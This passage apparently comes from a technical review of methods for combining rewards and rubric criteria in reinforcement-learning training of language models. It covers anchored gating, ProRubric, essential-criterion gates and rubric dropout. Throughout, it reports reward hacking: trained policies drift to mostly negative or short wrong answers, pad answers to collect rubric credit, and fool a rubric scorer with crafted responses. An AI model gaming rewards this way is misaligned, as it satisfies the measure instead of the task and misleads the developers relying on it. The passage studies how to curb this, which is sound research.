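where $R_1$ is the most important reward, called the anchor, and $\lambda_k$ sets the bonus for each of the others. The experiments used $\lambda = 1$. To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues trained briefly on each reward alone and picked the one that moved the policy the least, measured by KL divergence per token. In Qwen3-1.7B, this was 0.29 for correctness and 3.47 for brevity. The idea is that a reward with an easy exploit pulls the policy towards unusual responses. Correctness had the smallest shift in every test.

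On the negative-answer task, every weight between 0.1 and 0.5 on the second reward in the sum eventually led Qwen3-1.7B to give almost only negative answers. Smaller weights only delayed this. GRPO can cancel the weight when it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight contains no correct answer and one negative one. With a weight of 0.1, the negative answer gets a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. After the division, its advantage is 2.6, the same as with a weight of 1.

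A smooth version of "and" can fail for a related reason. Li and colleagues tried the log-sigmoid curve from *Transforming and Combining Rewards*, which flattens high scores before adding them. A pass-or-fail reward has only two values, so each requirement met raises the transformed total by the same amount. After GRPO's standardization, the advantages are the same as those from the plain sum.

Gating prevented the takeover in all these tests, at least for 500 steps. In the brevity experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, however, 39% of answers were short and wrong, compared with 7% after training on correctness alone, and single-answer accuracy fell from 0.310 to 0.282. Gating doesn't discourage short wrong answers, because a wrong answer gets no reward at any length.

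The method also assumes that one requirement clearly takes priority over the others. If safety and correctness both matter and neither can serve as the anchor, the method offers no solution. A reward that barely changes the policy in a short test run can still be a poor measure of what the developer wants.

### Criteria that must hold together

Developers who train on checklists usually add up the scores for the separate criteria. In medicine, a reminder to stay hydrated can then earn as much as the right decision about emergency care. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training, such as the phases of a medical consultation. The reward is

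$$R = \frac{\sum_g w_g \prod_{i \in g} s_i}{\sum_g w_g},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_g$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $g$. For pass-or-fail criteria, the product equals the minimum, so ProRubric takes a minimum within each group and a weighted mean across groups. A language model also rewrites each group as one description with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit.

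The paper compared the incentives before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescoring them. Mentioning a relevant item without analyzing it added 7.3 points out of 100 under the sum, but lowered the reward by 0.3 when the original criteria were grouped and raised it by 2.2 under ProRubric. Recommending a needless high-risk test barely changed the sum but lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the sum by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Developers can run this check on any aggregate without training a policy.

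The next table shows the results after training Qwen3-4B. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
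| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. However, giving partial credit within groups worked as well as requiring every criterion in a group to be met, and so did using a single overall score, which has no such requirement. The gain therefore seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, and it is not evidence that the strictness of a minimum helps.

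Some of ProRubric's benefit is that appropriateness falls more slowly. In repeat runs, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300. With ProRubric, it was still 50.3 after 50 steps and fell to 35.3 by step 300. But slower learning can't fully explain the benefit, because ProRubric also ended with higher coverage.

A KL penalty helped ProRubric more than it helped the sum. With a coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric kept appropriateness at 48.0 and scored 30.5 on coverage, while the sum scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage.

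ProRubric reduced and slowed the damage from reward hacking but did not prevent it. Because ProRubric adds the groups' scores, a policy can still raise its reward by writing longer answers, as long as they complete whole groups. Answers from the policy trained with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model and 11,700 for the policy trained on the weighted sum. Two judges who were not shown the criteria disagreed. One preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in 67% of the pairs it decided, and the other preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

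The wording of the groups matters more in other subjects. For science questions, whose criteria often ask for derivations, the weighted sum lowered scores on a broader appropriateness scale by 11.2 points. Grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of those points, and ProRubric recovered 7.5.

### Gates on essential criteria

A gate is less strict than a minimum over all criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. They label each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is a weighted sum of all the scores, but it drops to zero if the response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Additional criteria can therefore raise the reward only if the response passes the gate.

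Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores within a group before applying the gate, which makes it stricter than it looks. If every response in a group passes a criterion, the best one gets 1 and the worst gets 0.5. Suppose the best response scores 0.95 on both of two essential criteria and the worst scores 0.90 on both. After rescaling, the worst response counts as only partly meeting both criteria, so it earns nothing. This creates a learning signal where there was almost none, but passing the gate now depends partly on how good the other responses in the group are.

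Yu and colleagues compared their full method with training on checked final answers, using three datasets and 15 benchmarks.

| Training data | Checked answers only | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The untrained model averaged 73.5. On many benchmarks, the full method kept improving after training on checked answers alone had leveled off or declined. But the full method adds detailed criteria, a new scorer, rescaling and the gate together, so these results don't show what the gate contributes. They also come from the checkpoints with the best benchmark averages, so they can't show whether the gate prevents, delays or moves reward hacking.

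A gate depends on the accuracy of its scorer. In a separate audit, Yu and colleagues' scorer judged 95.0% of criteria correctly in ordinary responses, but it judged every criterion correctly in only 87.3% of responses. When responses were written to fool it, it wrongly gave credit in 18.0% of cases. This rose to 22.4% when the scorer was given the reference answer and to 21.2% when no program checked the values it extracted. Neither change had much effect on accuracy on ordinary responses, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the difference.

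### Leaving out criteria at random

A developer can also make it unpredictable which criteria count, rather than focus on the weakest one. *Rubric Dropout*, by Yang and colleagues, leaves out a random share $f$ of the criteria at each step. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

Let $\delta_i$ be how far a response scores above its group's average on criterion $i$, and let $w_i$ be that criterion's weight. If each criterion drops out independently, the response's total lead has

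$$\text{mean } (1-f)\sum_i w_i\delta_i \qquad \text{and variance } f(1-f)\sum_i w_i^2\delta_i^2.$$

Suppose one response leads by 0.8 on one criterion and another leads by 0.2 on each of four, all with weight 1. When dropout removes half the criteria, both leads average 0.4, but the standard deviation is 0.4 for the first and 0.2 for the second. An exploit that depends on a single criterion therefore gives a noisier signal than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism. Dropout changes only the scale of the average lead, so it doesn't remove the incentive for an exploit. It would probably slow or weaken reward hacking rather than prevent it.

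The results fit that expectation. The table gives the stronger judge's average score on separate benchmarks between steps 400 and 600.

| Model | Medicine: no dropout, 30%, 50% | Science: no dropout, 30%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2, 29.2, 30.1 | 50.4, 56.8, 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2, 23.9, 26.2 | 41.6, 47.0, 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3, 18.0, 16.3 | 34.4, 36.8, 37.8 |

Dropout had little effect on the highest score reached during training, but scores fell less afterwards. The gap also persisted in Yang and colleagues' longer runs, which suggests that dropout partly prevents the decline and does not only delay it. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

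The method works less well when criteria overlap. If two criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of dropping out, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tested dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at every model size. They also tried an existing method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differ most. It scored 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 without any intervention. This suggests that concentrating training on a few criteria can lower scores, though this method doesn't select the lowest score as a minimum does.

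Dropout also needs many criteria to work. Li and colleagues tried it with only correctness and brevity, dropping the brevity reward for a random half of the groups. Single-answer accuracy was 0.166 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.203 for Qwen3-4B, far below the 0.310 and 0.503 from training on correctness alone. With so few rewards, dropping brevity, the easy one, half the time is much like giving it a smaller weight. On the negative-answer task, dropout left Qwen3-4B's accuracy almost intact at 0.488, but Qwen3-1.7B's fell to 0.028.
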